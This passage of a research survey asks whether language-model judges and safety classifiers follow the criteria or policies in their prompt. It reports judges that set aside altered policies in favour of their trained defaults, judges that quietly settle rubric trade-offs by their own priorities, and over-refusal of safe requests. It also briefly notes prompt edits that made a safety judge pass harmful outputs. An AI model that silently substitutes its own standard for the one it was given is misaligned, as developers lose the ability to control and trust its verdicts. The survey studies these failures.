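*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) later corrected an averaging error in the original results. By its figures, RewardAnything scored 85.6% on the easy pairs and 81.5% on the hard ones, where the wrong answer looked more impressive. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model that outputs only a number, fell from 92.5% to 43.1%, which is worse than chance.

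Training explains only part of RewardAnything's score. The untrained Qwen3-8B, given the same principle, scored 74.4% on the hard pairs by the original averaging, compared with 84.4% for RewardAnything. Much of the ability was already in the base model, as the view would predict.

The wording of the principle also mattered. RewardAnything's accuracy on the hard pairs was 82.5% when the principle was to judge by correctness alone, and notably lower when length and correctness had equal weight. A bare list of objectives could do worse than the instruction "Good responses are preferred", presumably because the judge had to decide how to balance them. Yu and colleagues conclude that users need to state which objective takes priority.

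The principle in this test was to prefer correct answers, which developers already want from almost every model. A judge using a tutor's criteria has to mark down a correct and complete answer, and RM-Bench has no pairs that test this.

### Training a model with one written principle

Yu and colleagues also used RewardAnything to train another model, Qwen3-8B. They wanted it to refuse harmful requests gently, offering an alternative, without refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They put these aims into one principle, which was not among the original 200. A similar principle on their project page puts safety first, without oversensitive refusals, followed by warmth, appropriate humour and helpfulness in equal measure.

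The training used 2,000 requests, with no preference data and no other reward. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B on the same requests with Skywork, a reward model that outputs only a number and did well on safety in RM-Bench. They tested the trained models on XSTest, which has 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe requests.

The model trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original Qwen3-8B or the Skywork version. It still refused most unsafe requests, but more of its refusals were sympathetic and offered an alternative. GPT-4.1 also preferred this model's writing in a general comparison on MT-Bench.

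This is good evidence that a paragraph of text can replace a preference dataset, but weaker evidence that the principle caused the improvement, since RewardAnything may have favoured warm, considerate refusals without it. Training another copy with the same judge and an opposing principle, such as a preference for curt refusals, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### Yes-or-no principles from human feedback

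Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA took their principles from annotators' comments instead of writing them themselves. They started with about 40,000 requests, each with two answers and comments from up to three annotators. A language model extracted principles from the comments, recorded whether the answer met each one, as in "code readability: no", and cited the supporting passage. The researchers dropped principles that an answer only partly met, and kept the rest only if every other annotator had made a similar point. This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 33,000 training examples, with 1,414 distinct principles.

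They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to say whether an answer meets a principle. The reward for answer *y* to request *x* under principle *P* is

*r* = log *p*(Yes | *P*, *x*, *y*) − log *p*(No | *P*, *x*, *y*)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the reward is about 2.2. If the two are equally likely, the reward is 0. The model produces a single word, so it takes less than a tenth of a second per task, but it gives no explanation. The researchers also trained a generative judge, based on Qwen3-32B, that reasons before it answers.

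To test both, they built PrincipleBench from 487 pairs of answers. All three human annotators agreed that one answer in each pair meets a principle and the other does not. Unlike RABench, it does not rely on labels from models. RewardAnything scored 73.5%, the new generative judge 83.8% and the single-word model 91.6%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the generative judges that compare answers. They had to pick the right answer in both orders, while a model that scores each answer separately is unaffected by their order. RewardAnything is sensitive to order. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult factual and reasoning questions, it scored 77.1% when the correct answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

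A more serious problem is that a number-only model trained on similar data, which never sees a principle, scored 89.5% on PrincipleBench. Reading the principle therefore added about 2 points. The principles cover qualities such as clarity, relevance and freedom from repetition, and an answer that is better on one of them is usually better overall. PrincipleBench has trustworthy labels, but like Preference Bench, it has few cases where the principle favors one answer and overall quality favors the other.

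Another experiment in the same paper is more informative. The researchers normally gave the single-word model a principle suited to each part of a benchmark. When they used "accuracy of information" for every part instead, the model's score on JudgeBench fell from 76.3% to 70.9%. The model and the answers were the same, so the change in principle must have caused the drop.

Training Qwen3-32B with rewards from the generative judge raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult chatbot requests, from 44.0% to 55.6%. Training it with a reward model that outputs only a number raised the score to 47.5%. Qwen3-32B never saw the principles during training, so it had to learn them from the rewards. However, Arena Hard measures general quality, not suitability for a role.

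More recent judges have higher general accuracy than RewardAnything. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports averages across RM-Bench and JudgeBench of 72.9% for RewardAnything, 83.8% for NVIDIA's generative judge and 84.6% for its own 30-billion-parameter judge. Both benchmarks mainly reward correctness, so these gains don't necessarily mean that the newer judges follow criteria better. *AdaPRA* (2026) extends rubric-based judging to an AI agent's work on a whole data-science task, and lets the judge revise the rubrics it is given. That could help when a rubric is badly written, but it also lets the judge replace the user's criteria with its own.

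### Writing a user's preferences into the weights

The small reward models in *Using Context Is Not Enough* seem to count against the view, because most of their verdicts survived a reversal of the user's past choices in the prompt. Rewording the prompt did not help. Wang, Zhao and colleagues responded with test-time training, which updates a small set of weights, *W*, for every past choice:

*W* ← *W* + η **v** (**k**⁺ − **k**⁻)ᵀ

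Here **k**⁺ and **k**⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, **v** is a direction associated with high reward, and η is the step size. The updates raise the scores of answers that resemble the user's past choices and lower the scores of those that resemble the rejected ones.

The researchers proved, for a simplified model with one adapted layer, that reversing all the user's choices exactly reverses the effect of the updates. Suppose the model initially prefers answer A to answer B by 1 point, and the user's history adds 2 points in A's favour. A then wins by 3 points, but if the history is reversed, B wins by 1. If the model had initially preferred A by 3 points, A would still win by 1 after the reversal. Default preferences that are too strong for the history to overturn may be one reason why the method changed 78% of the verdicts and not all of them.

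Accuracy also rose. With a model of half a billion parameters, it went from 53.3% to 75.4% on one dataset, but only from 60.5% to 64.0% on another. So even very small judges can learn to follow the direction of a user's preferences. However, the method takes those preferences out of the prompt, so the result only partly supports the view that judges can take their criteria from the prompt. The method also needs past choices to learn from, which a school with a written tutoring policy may not have.

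### Classifiers that read a developer's policy

Some content moderation products use the same idea. A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and is not given the policy behind the labels, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two open models that instead read a policy along with the content and decide whether the content breaks it. For example, a gaming forum could supply a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site could supply one on fake reviews. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

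OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once, counting an item as correct only if a model got every policy right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the models they were built from, 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking, and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These scores look low partly because of the scoring rule. A classifier that was right 90% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score only 59%.

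Training helped much less on two public moderation datasets, improving on the base models by 2 to 5 points. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat a model that works from the policy alone. Such a classifier may therefore be more accurate for a risk that stays the same.

In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) held out 20 categories of content before generating any policies, so their comparison includes policies on subjects absent from training. They measured F1, which penalizes both missed violations and false alarms. Their small tuned model scored 88.2, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model 86.7, and DynaGuard, another classifier that reads policies, 79.6. Gemma-4-26b, a general model without such tuning, scored 88.8. This is the clearest support for the claim that capable models can already apply the policies they are given.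 But WildGuard, which has a fixed set of safety categories, still scored 77.5, so a model can also do fairly well on this test by relying on ordinary ideas of harm.

*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, warns that a model may learn to associate certain content with certain labels and keep applying those labels when the policy changes. The developers therefore edited policies by adding exemptions or widening a rule, and relabelled the same content under each version, so a model could not succeed by learning one label for it. On tests with changing policies, SingGuard's accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of similar type. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) similarly reports that, for images, existing models often recognised risky content without following the changed policy. Training on paired examples helped them follow it.

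These results suggest that training on conflict cases teaches judges to follow criteria that oppose their defaults, though at 74% accuracy they still err in about a quarter of cases. Alloula and colleagues tested judges without such training, using strict and lenient safety policies, and the results were less favourable.

### Whether the skill extends to roles

RewardAnything's 200 principles are mostly about how an answer reads or is organised. Of these, 47 concern style, 36 tone and 29 content, and the rest concern structure and logic. A judge that has learned to prefer plain language or a clear layout may not have learned what a tutor should do for a pupil.

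Supporters can answer that a role's criteria are principles like these. "Prefer replies that lead the pupil to the next step" is no harder to understand than a principle about humour, and the safety case study combined several aims in order of priority. Moderation policies are even more like a role's rules, because they contain exceptions and can forbid something that is acceptable elsewhere.

But unlike the tutor's principle, a principle about style usually leaves the judge free to reward the more helpful answer. Some judges have done badly when researchers reversed their criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reversed the meaning of medical rubrics and found that the verdict changed as it should in only 16.8% of pairs in one set and 32.2% in another. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversed rubrics, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Yu and colleagues have not run an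 equivalent test on RewardAnything, and they leave its sensitivity to small changes in a principle's wording to future work.

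## The view that trained-in preferences win when they conflict with the criteria

The low flip rates on reversed medical rubrics fit Alloula and colleagues' argument that judges follow written criteria mostly when the criteria match what the judges learned in training. Alloula and colleagues' evidence comes from safety labelling, in which a judge decides whether a text is safe or unsafe.

### Recognising content, then applying the policy

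Alloula and colleagues divide a verdict into two steps. The judge first works out what the text contains, meaning which safety category it touches, if any, and how severely. It then applies the policy, which determines which combinations of category and severity count as unsafe. For a text *x* and a policy *s*, the verdict is

*f*(*x* | *s*) = *g*(*h*(*x*), *s*)

where *h* is the recognition step and *g* is the application step. Suppose a policy bans any mention of alcohol, and a user writes about "alky", a slang word for it. A judge that doesn't know the word fails at the first step, and a definition in the prompt should help. A judge that knows the word but still passes the message because drinking is normally harmless fails at the second.

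Training gives the judge a prior at each step, meaning an expectation it has before reading the prompt. The researchers suggest that expectations about what words mean come largely from the web text used in early training, and expectations about what is unsafe from later safety training. They compare the effect of the prompt to a Bayesian update, in which new evidence shifts a prior less when the prior is stronger.

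Suppose, for example, that training has left a judge with odds of 99 to 1 that a certain kind of content is unsafe, and that a policy calling it safe counts as evidence of 20 to 1 the other way. The resulting odds are 99 to 20, or about 5 to 1 that the content is unsafe, so the verdict doesn't change. Given the same policy, a judge that started with even odds would reach odds of 20 to 1 that the content is safe.

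Cao and colleagues make a similar distinction outside safety. They note that getting better at recognizing an answer's qualities does not settle whose standards a judge should follow.

### Thirteen judges and five policies

Ten of the 13 judges were general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Cohere's Command A, Qwen3-235B and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya. The other three were models tuned for safety classification: Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

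Most of the tests used three datasets. MultilingualPrompts has 779 user requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Its safe requests closely resemble unsafe ones, and about half of the requests require local knowledge to understand. NovelPrompts has 194 English requests that refer to slang or events from after July 2024, which is close to the training cutoff for many of the judges. The third dataset was a sample of 1,000 items from Sorry-Bench, a public benchmark in which the judge decides whether a model complied with an unsafe request. People had labelled the category and severity of each item in the first two datasets, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under a new policy without collecting new labels.

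The judges saw five versions of the instructions:

- no policy
- a base policy, under which serious content in any of five categories is unsafe (misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate) but neutral information about most of them is safe
- policy A, which makes all self-harm content safe and all sexual content unsafe
- policy B, which makes any mention of the five categories unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources
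- a deliberately absurd policy, under which only ball sports are unsafe

The researchers wrote equivalent changes for Sorry-Bench, which has different categories. They ran each judge five times and told it to reply with only the label, so the verdicts lack the written assessment that a generative judge normally provides.

### How few verdicts changed

Removing the base policy changed accuracy by no more than about 0.02 on any dataset, which suggests that the policy closely matched the judges' own standards. Alloula and colleagues think this match is plausible because the large AI companies' safety policies have much in common, and some of the companies have worked together on a shared list of hazards.

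The altered policies were harder to follow. On the multilingual requests, they required changes to more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Accuracy under the new policies was up to 0.15 lower than under the base policy. If the judges had labelled every request correctly under the base policy, their required-flip rate would be at most about a third, and lower if some of their changes were not required. This limit is approximate because the judges got about a third of these difficult requests wrong even under the base policy. For example, a judge that had already called a neutral request unsafe would not need to change its verdict under policy B.

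The judges could also have misread the requests or lost track of the policy's exceptions. To test this, the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety, while keeping the same topics and boundaries. On the multilingual requests, the judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to policies A and B.

If the judge couldn't tell neutral information from encouragement, or couldn't follow the policy, it should have had the same trouble with either set of labels. Nothing in safety training would lead a judge to associate self-harm with the number 1. The result therefore suggests that the cause is the judge's learned sense of what "unsafe" means, which belongs to the second step.

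The accuracy figures are more mixed. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on the two classes, so guessing would score 50%.

| Material judged | Policy | "Safe" and "unsafe" | "1" and "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | Base | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| | A | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| | B | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Multilingual requests with answers | Base | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| | A | 68.9% | 69.3% |
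| | B | 68.4% | 49.4% |
| Novel requests | Base | 66.4% | 67.5% |
| | A | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| | B | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| Novel requests with answers | Base | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| | A | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| | B | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Sorry-Bench answers | Base | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| | A | 80.2% | 82.7% |
| | B | 73.2% | 76.9% |

The results for policy A on the multilingual requests support the view most clearly. Accuracy fell by almost 10 points under the safety labels, and the neutral labels reversed the whole drop. Under policy B, however, the neutral labels barely helped with the same requests, and when the judges assessed answers, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the level of guessing. Some of the extra changes were probably mistakes.

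Besides their labels, the two prompts differed in how they defined the classes. The safety prompt defined low and high severity for each topic and classified high severity as unsafe. The neutral prompt left out severity levels and directly specified which content belonged in each class. This simpler wording may explain part of the gain, though it made little difference under the base policy.

### The pull of a familiar label

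Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, found a similar effect of labels in political research, where language models sort texts into categories defined in a codebook. The researchers moved each definition to a different label, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". A model that followed the codebook would then label a march "rally", while one that relied on the word's usual meaning would still label it "march".

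On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in 10.8% of cases and kept the original labels in 55.8%. On party manifestos, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%, and most of the other verdicts matched neither. In a smaller test on the protest reports, the larger Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, also kept the original labels more often than it followed the new definitions (57% versus 24.5%).

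The researchers fine-tuned two small models on human-labelled examples from three datasets. This raised the models' accuracy with the original codebook, but it also made them keep the original labels more often when the definitions changed. The increase ranged from 5 to 29 percentage points across the six combinations of model and dataset. The tuned models followed the new definitions more often in only one combination, by 2 points.

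This test is harsher than a change of safety policy, because "rally" still means rally in ordinary English and a model could reasonably treat the codebook as mistaken. The models are also old. But changing the examples in the prompt did help. When Mistral's prompt included examples labelled according to the original codebook, it scored about 0.02 out of 1 for following the new definitions. After the researchers relabelled those examples to match the new definitions, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. A tutor's criteria might likewise have more effect alongside a few graded replies than alone.

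### Judges that followed an absurd policy

The ball-sports policy tested whether the judges could follow an unfamiliar policy at all. Most judges were more than 95% accurate on 240 synthetic items about ball sports, other sports and unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis. Llama Guard and Nemotron, both tuned for safety, did significantly worse.

Alloula and colleagues then kept the sports policy but gave the judges the multilingual safety requests. None of these requests mentions sport, so the policy made all of them safe, even those that would normally be unsafe. Most judges called them all safe. The exceptions included Tiny Aya and the Claude models, which called 15 to 45% of the normally unsafe requests unsafe despite the policy.

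Those exceptions support the view, since the task was easy and the errors were in the direction of ordinary safety rules. It is harder to explain the majority of judges this way, because they set aside their usual standard completely for a policy about football and tennis, yet often failed to follow a modest change to a normal safety policy. Perhaps the altered policies looked like ordinary safety policies, so the judges treated the task as the usual one, while the sports policy clearly called for something else. If so, judges may be most likely to depart from a role's criteria when those criteria resemble a general rubric with one or two items changed, such as a tutor's rubric that rewards accuracy, clarity and relevance but penalizes complete solutions.

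Judges that changed more verdicts under policy A also tended to change more under policy B, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65 across the three datasets. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Neither steerability nor sensitivity to added facts correlated significantly with accuracy, so a developer can't find a steerable judge by picking the one that agrees most with human labels.

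### Facts are easier to supply than standards

Alloula and colleagues also tested the recognition step by adding a short explanation of an unfamiliar term or event to the prompt, without changing the policy. They define context-sensitivity as the share of verdicts that change when the explanation is added.

On NovelPrompts, the explanations raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average. The gain was 0.09 for gpt-oss-20b, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. With the explanations, Command A and the 70-billion-parameter Llama performed about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Explanations taken from other items had little effect, so the longer prompt alone doesn't account for the gain.

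On MultilingualPrompts, the explanations did not consistently help, and judges kept their original verdicts on more than 70% of the requests. This is probably because most of the judges already knew the regional terms. About 25% of the words in NovelPrompts were missing from a large sample of web text, compared with about 3% in MultilingualPrompts. In both datasets, judges were more likely to change their verdicts on requests with rarer words.

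Word frequency is a rough measure of a judge's knowledge, because a common word can acquire a new meaning. For example, "learn Chinese" had become an insult for underperforming athletes, implying that they would soon be playing in China. Explaining the phrase didn't change any judge's verdict on a request about it, though the request may have looked harmless with or without the explanation.

This suggests that a judge will use some parts of a role's context more easily than others. It can probably use the fact that a pupil's textbook has an unusual name for factoring, but it may be less likely to follow a criterion that makes a correct and complete solution the worse reply.

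### Earlier signs that rubrics added little

Researchers had already questioned whether judges use their instructions. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) compared increasingly detailed prompts on eight datasets that people had scored by 34 criteria. The shortest prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. The next added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality". The most detailed also defined the criterion and described what each score meant.

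GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human scores rose from 0.414 with the shortest prompt to 0.468 when the prompt named the criterion, but only to 0.469 with the full rubric. The rubric lowered the correlation from 0.367 to 0.334 for Phi-3, a smaller model, and raised it from 0.294 to 0.352 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

Murugadoss and colleagues also scored texts without a prompt, using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. For the smaller Mistral model, perplexity matched human scores better than any of the prompts. Across the models, it matched them especially well for fluency and similar qualities. A model can therefore agree with human graders to some extent just by rating text higher when it resembles its training data.

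Full rubrics did help with less conventional criteria. On a set of short stories with criteria such as relatedness, the average correlation rose from 0.273 with the criterion's name to 0.340 with the rubric. This fits the view too, since a definition is most useful where the judge has no strong default. But the rubrics in these tests described the standards the human graders had used, so the results give no direct evidence about conflicts between criteria and preferences. The researchers left tests of instructions that contradict a model's prior judgments to future work.

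### When resistance is desirable

The main objection to generalising from Alloula and colleagues is that developers may want safety judges to resist some policies in their prompts. If a judge accepted any policy it was given, anyone who could edit the prompt could make it approve anything. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of language models as judges, cites work in which simple changes to the prompt made a safety judge classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that a more adaptable judge is also more vulnerable to bad information.

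Under Policy A, even encouragement to self-harm counts as safe. If the verdicts were used as training rewards, a judge that followed the policy would stop penalising such answers, so a developer could reasonably prefer a judge that refused to apply it. RewardAnything's rule against endorsing harmful content similarly limits which criteria a judge will follow.

However, the judges also resisted policy B, which only made the rules stricter. A strict policy can also do harm, for instance by blocking someone looking for help, but a school or a children's game might have good reasons to use one. Ignoring it protects nobody from dangerous content. Judges that resisted one altered policy also tended to resist the other, which suggests a general reluctance to depart from the usual rules more than a considered refusal of dangerous ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because policy A was also stricter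 in some ways.

Even when a judge is right to resist a policy, the developer should be able to see that it is resisting. The judges in this study could only answer "safe" or "unsafe", so one that objected to the policy had no accepted way to report it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals separately, and GPT-5.5 refused in 7.9% of cases. A refusal shows the developer that the judge isn't applying the policy. A verdict based on a different standard looks the same as one that follows the policy, and in training it would be used as a reward.

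### Answers and newer judges

Most of the analysis concerned users' requests, but a generative judge usually assesses answers. Alloula and colleagues report consistent results for both, though accuracy fell less for answers. On the multilingual data, accuracy under policies A and B was 10 and 13 points below the base policy for requests, and about 4 points below for answers. On Sorry-Bench, accuracy was slightly higher under the altered policy A than under the base policy. The correct labels differ between policies, so these comparisons partly reflect how hard each policy is to apply. They still suggest that the figure of 5% where more than 15% was required should not be applied to answers.

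The results also may not hold for later judges. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* had already found that some judges could adapt, in tests that included a change from a strict policy to a lenient one. Developers have also trained guard models, such as *SingGuard*, to adapt to the policy they are given. *PolicyShiftGuard* strictly tests this ability by giving a model credit for an image only if it is right under both opposing policies.

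Zhang and colleagues tested more recent general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 1,000 conversations. Each model had to list every rule that a conversation broke, under policies at three levels. First-level policies had about 16 separate rules. Second-level policies added exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules. Third-level policies had a similar structure but used invented terms that could not have appeared in the models' training data. GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

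A single error fails the whole case, as in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-safeguard on several policies at once. If all the rules were equally hard and the errors were independent, GPT-5.5 would have been right on about 96% of individual rules at the first two levels and 94% at the third.

Many of the mistakes had little to do with safety defaults. Models matched a keyword without checking who had said it, or treated statements the chatbot had quoted or denied as ones it endorsed. They also applied exceptions whose conditions had not been met. The invented terms should have weakened any default, much as the neutral labels did, but the level that used them was the hardest, since the models had to learn a new vocabulary and apply more rules. A judge with no contrary preference can still fail to apply its criteria. The benchmark doesn't separate out the cases where a rule conflicts with a model's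 usual standard, so it can't show whether newer judges are less rigid.

### Whether defaults about helpfulness are as rigid

In the most direct test outside safety, by Jia and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was right under both of two opposed criteria for at least 85% of pairs, compared with a rough ceiling of a third for the safety judges. The Qwen3 models were less accurate on unfamiliar topics when the criteria went against the original voter's choice, by about 10 points for the smallest model and 5 for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. On unfamiliar kinds of criteria, the gap for the largest model was nearly 10 points.

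So defaults about general quality do affect verdicts, but in this test they were much weaker than the safety defaults. The answer pairs may be part of the reason. Two annotators reviewed 50 of them and found both answers acceptable more than 92% of the time. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the voters' choices without any criteria could predict only about 65% of new choices, so there was little shared preference for the criteria to override. A preference for correct and complete answers is probably stronger, since developers reward it in almost every kind of training.

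AI judges have followed the given criteria less closely in tests where those criteria conflict more strongly with their default preferences. Pitis and colleagues found that even GPT-4 Turbo only partly reversed its verdicts when told to prefer bad answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* describes research in which judges often applied their own interpretation of common quality criteria instead of the one in the prompt.

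*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge with reversed medical rubrics. The judge's failure to respond to the reversal is only weak evidence of an even more rigid default, because it may be insensitive to its input in general. In a control, the researchers kept the rubric fixed and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge correctly changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

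None of these tests requires a judge to mark down a correct, complete answer because of the role of whoever gave it. The neutral-label control could be adapted to test this with the garden problem. In one prompt, the judge would choose the better reply by the tutor's criteria. In another, it would sort the same two replies into class 1, defined as replies that guide the pupil without revealing the dimensions, and class 2, defined as replies that reveal them. A judge that sorted them correctly but preferred the full solution would have recognised the difference and failed to apply the tutor's standard.

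## The view that defaults decide what the criteria leave open

A third view, which draws on work by Pan and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues, is that judges may apply each criterion well enough, but their own priorities determine the verdict when criteria conflict and they have no rule for trading them off. Suppose a judge's criteria are that a good reply teaches the method and saves the pupil time. The hint does better on the first and the full solution on the second. A judge that recognises the hint and still prefers the solution has not necessarily disobeyed its criteria, because it was never told which matters more.

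*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined two datasets of human preferences and found that the people who labeled them, too, had a great deal of discretion when principles conflicted, and often used it arbitrarily. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve models more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values, and found that their priorities differed systematically between model families. The models were answering requests rather than judging answers, but a judge built on one of them may well inherit its priorities.

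### When a rubric supports a verdict

Pan and colleagues use the question "How can I get to campus?" to illustrate the problem. Answer A says to walk or take the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B makes one short recommendation. Each answer passes two of the rubric's four items.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
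| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting and loses by the same margin under the second. The rubric permits both weightings, so it gives no reason to prefer either answer.

A rubric supports a verdict only if every weighting it permits favours the same answer. Let *x*_*k* be A's lead over B on criterion *k*, *w*_*k* the weight of that criterion, and *W* the set of permitted weightings. Then A is the supported winner if

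min_{*w* ∈ *W*} Σ_*k* *w*_*k* *x*_*k* > 0

and B is the supported winner if the maximum of the same sum is below zero. In the travel example the sum runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so neither condition holds. If a rubric says nothing about weights except that every criterion counts for something, an answer has to be at least as good as its rival on every criterion, and better on at least one, to win.

When the criteria don't support a winner, a judge that names one has added a premise. If it writes that cost matters more here than brevity, a reader can see the premise and reject it. Pan and colleagues call it silent value completion when the judge just names A. The term describes only the verdict, not what the judge was "thinking". The verdict may even match a human grader's, so measuring agreement with people would not reveal the problem.

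### What judges do when criteria conflict

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test this without the risk that a judge misreads the answers. It uses simple tasks and five criteria that a program can check: correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly say that 66 is larger than 11. One includes all the required supporting facts but exceeds the word limit, while the other stays within the limit but leaves out some of the facts. In the main test, the judges saw only a list of which answer each criterion favoured, not the answers themselves. Their instructions were to name a winner only if no criterion favoured the other answer, to report a tie or an undetermined result otherwise, and not to use weights, priorities or majority votes.

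Six open models, with reasoning turned off in those that had it, correctly judged all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 equal pairs. On the 1,345 conflicts, the rate at which they named a winner anyway ranged from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

These judges broke an explicit rule, though, so their breaches are not quite evidence of what judges do when a rule is missing. A closer test used an ordinary prompt that gave the same models the rubric and both answers and asked which was better overall, with ties allowed. On 849 of the conflicts, the six models named a winner 97% to 100% of the time. They could return only a label, so they could not state a premise, and a judge might fairly read "better overall" as permission to weigh the criteria itself. Even so, judges of this kind seldom decline to name a winner unless told to.

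When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers in the main test, the models kept the same choice in 577 cases, and each time they had chosen the answer that won more criteria. The same pairs recur across models, so these are not 577 independent observations. Many other choices depended on the order. Mistral-Small, for example, named a winner only when the answer with more criteria in its favour came first. The default in this test looks more like counting criteria than applying a set of values. That could still matter for a tutor, because if a rubric has one item on withholding the solution and four on accuracy, clarity, completeness and tone, the full solution to the garden problem could win by four to one.

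With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. A judge can only follow a rule it has been given, however. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the actual answers for 200 conflict pairs, in both orders, and never named a winner when the prompt stated the rule. When the prompt left trade-offs open, it named one in 176 of the 400 cases. In 119 of those, or 29.8% of the 400, it gave no premise, and 52 of the verdicts came with no explanation of any kind. It had correctly reported that the criteria conflicted in all 400. (The two prompts also asked for different output, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.)

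GPT-6.1-sol also counted criteria. It named a winner in 5% of cases where one criterion favoured each answer, 66% where the split was two to one, and 96% where it was four to one. When it named a winner in an uneven split, it always chose the answer favoured by more criteria. Counting is sensible for some purposes, and the model named no winner in more than half of the conflicts. But counting treats the criteria as equally important, which the rubric did not specify.

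### The same test on real answers

TradeoffBench answers are artificial, so Pan and colleagues repeated the test on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of chatbot answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They used 73 pairs for which all four people agreed on which answer, if either, was better on each criterion. The criteria conflicted in 23 of these pairs.

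Without a trade-off rule, GPT-6.1-sol reported 37 conflicts across both orders and still named a winner in 36. It stated its premise in 29 of those and omitted it in six, and one case was unclear. It therefore stated its priorities more often on real answers than on the artificial ones.

When the prompt said not to settle conflicts between criteria, GPT-6.1-sol never named a winner if its own scores showed a conflict. But it did name a winner in 16 of 45 presentations of the 23 pairs that all four people had scored as conflicts. Three open models, also with reasoning, did so in 25 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29 presentations. Every one of these verdicts followed the instruction, because the judge had scored the winner at least as high as the other answer on every criterion.

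This is a problem for the view, which assumes that judges apply each criterion correctly. A trade-off rule doesn't help if the judge misses the trade-off. A judge's overall preference may affect its scores on the separate criteria. For example, a judge that favours the full solution to the garden problem might also rate it higher for teaching the method. The scores would then show no conflict, and the verdict would appear fully supported.

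People also score the same criteria differently. Pan and colleagues used each MultiPref rater's own scores on the three criteria to pick a winner, but only where those scores did not conflict. That winner contradicted the rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average scores of the other three raters instead, the figure was 28.8%. Scores from a single other rater gave a similar figure on a smaller set, so averaging was not the cause. For criteria as broad as helpfulness, a developer therefore has to decide whose interpretation to use as well as how much weight to give each criterion.

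### How far judges agree on the qualities of an answer

Cao and colleagues studied the two steps separately and on a much larger scale. In their terms, perception is judging which answer has more of a quality such as clarity or detail, and prioritisation is deciding how much each quality counts. Their 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets, first overall and then on each of 87 attributes. The attribute comparisons alone took 182.7 million model calls.

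In one pair, the user asks to be reminded in 30 minutes to pick up milk. In the first answer, the assistant says it has no concept of response time and offers instructions for setting an alarm. In the second, it says, "Sure, I'll remind you". All 21 judges found the second answer more direct. Seventeen found the first more open about the assistant's limitations, and none found the second more so. Yet the judges split 10 to 11 on which answer was better, and seven human raters split 3 to 4. If the prompt had included whether the assistant could set reminders, that would presumably have settled which answer was better.

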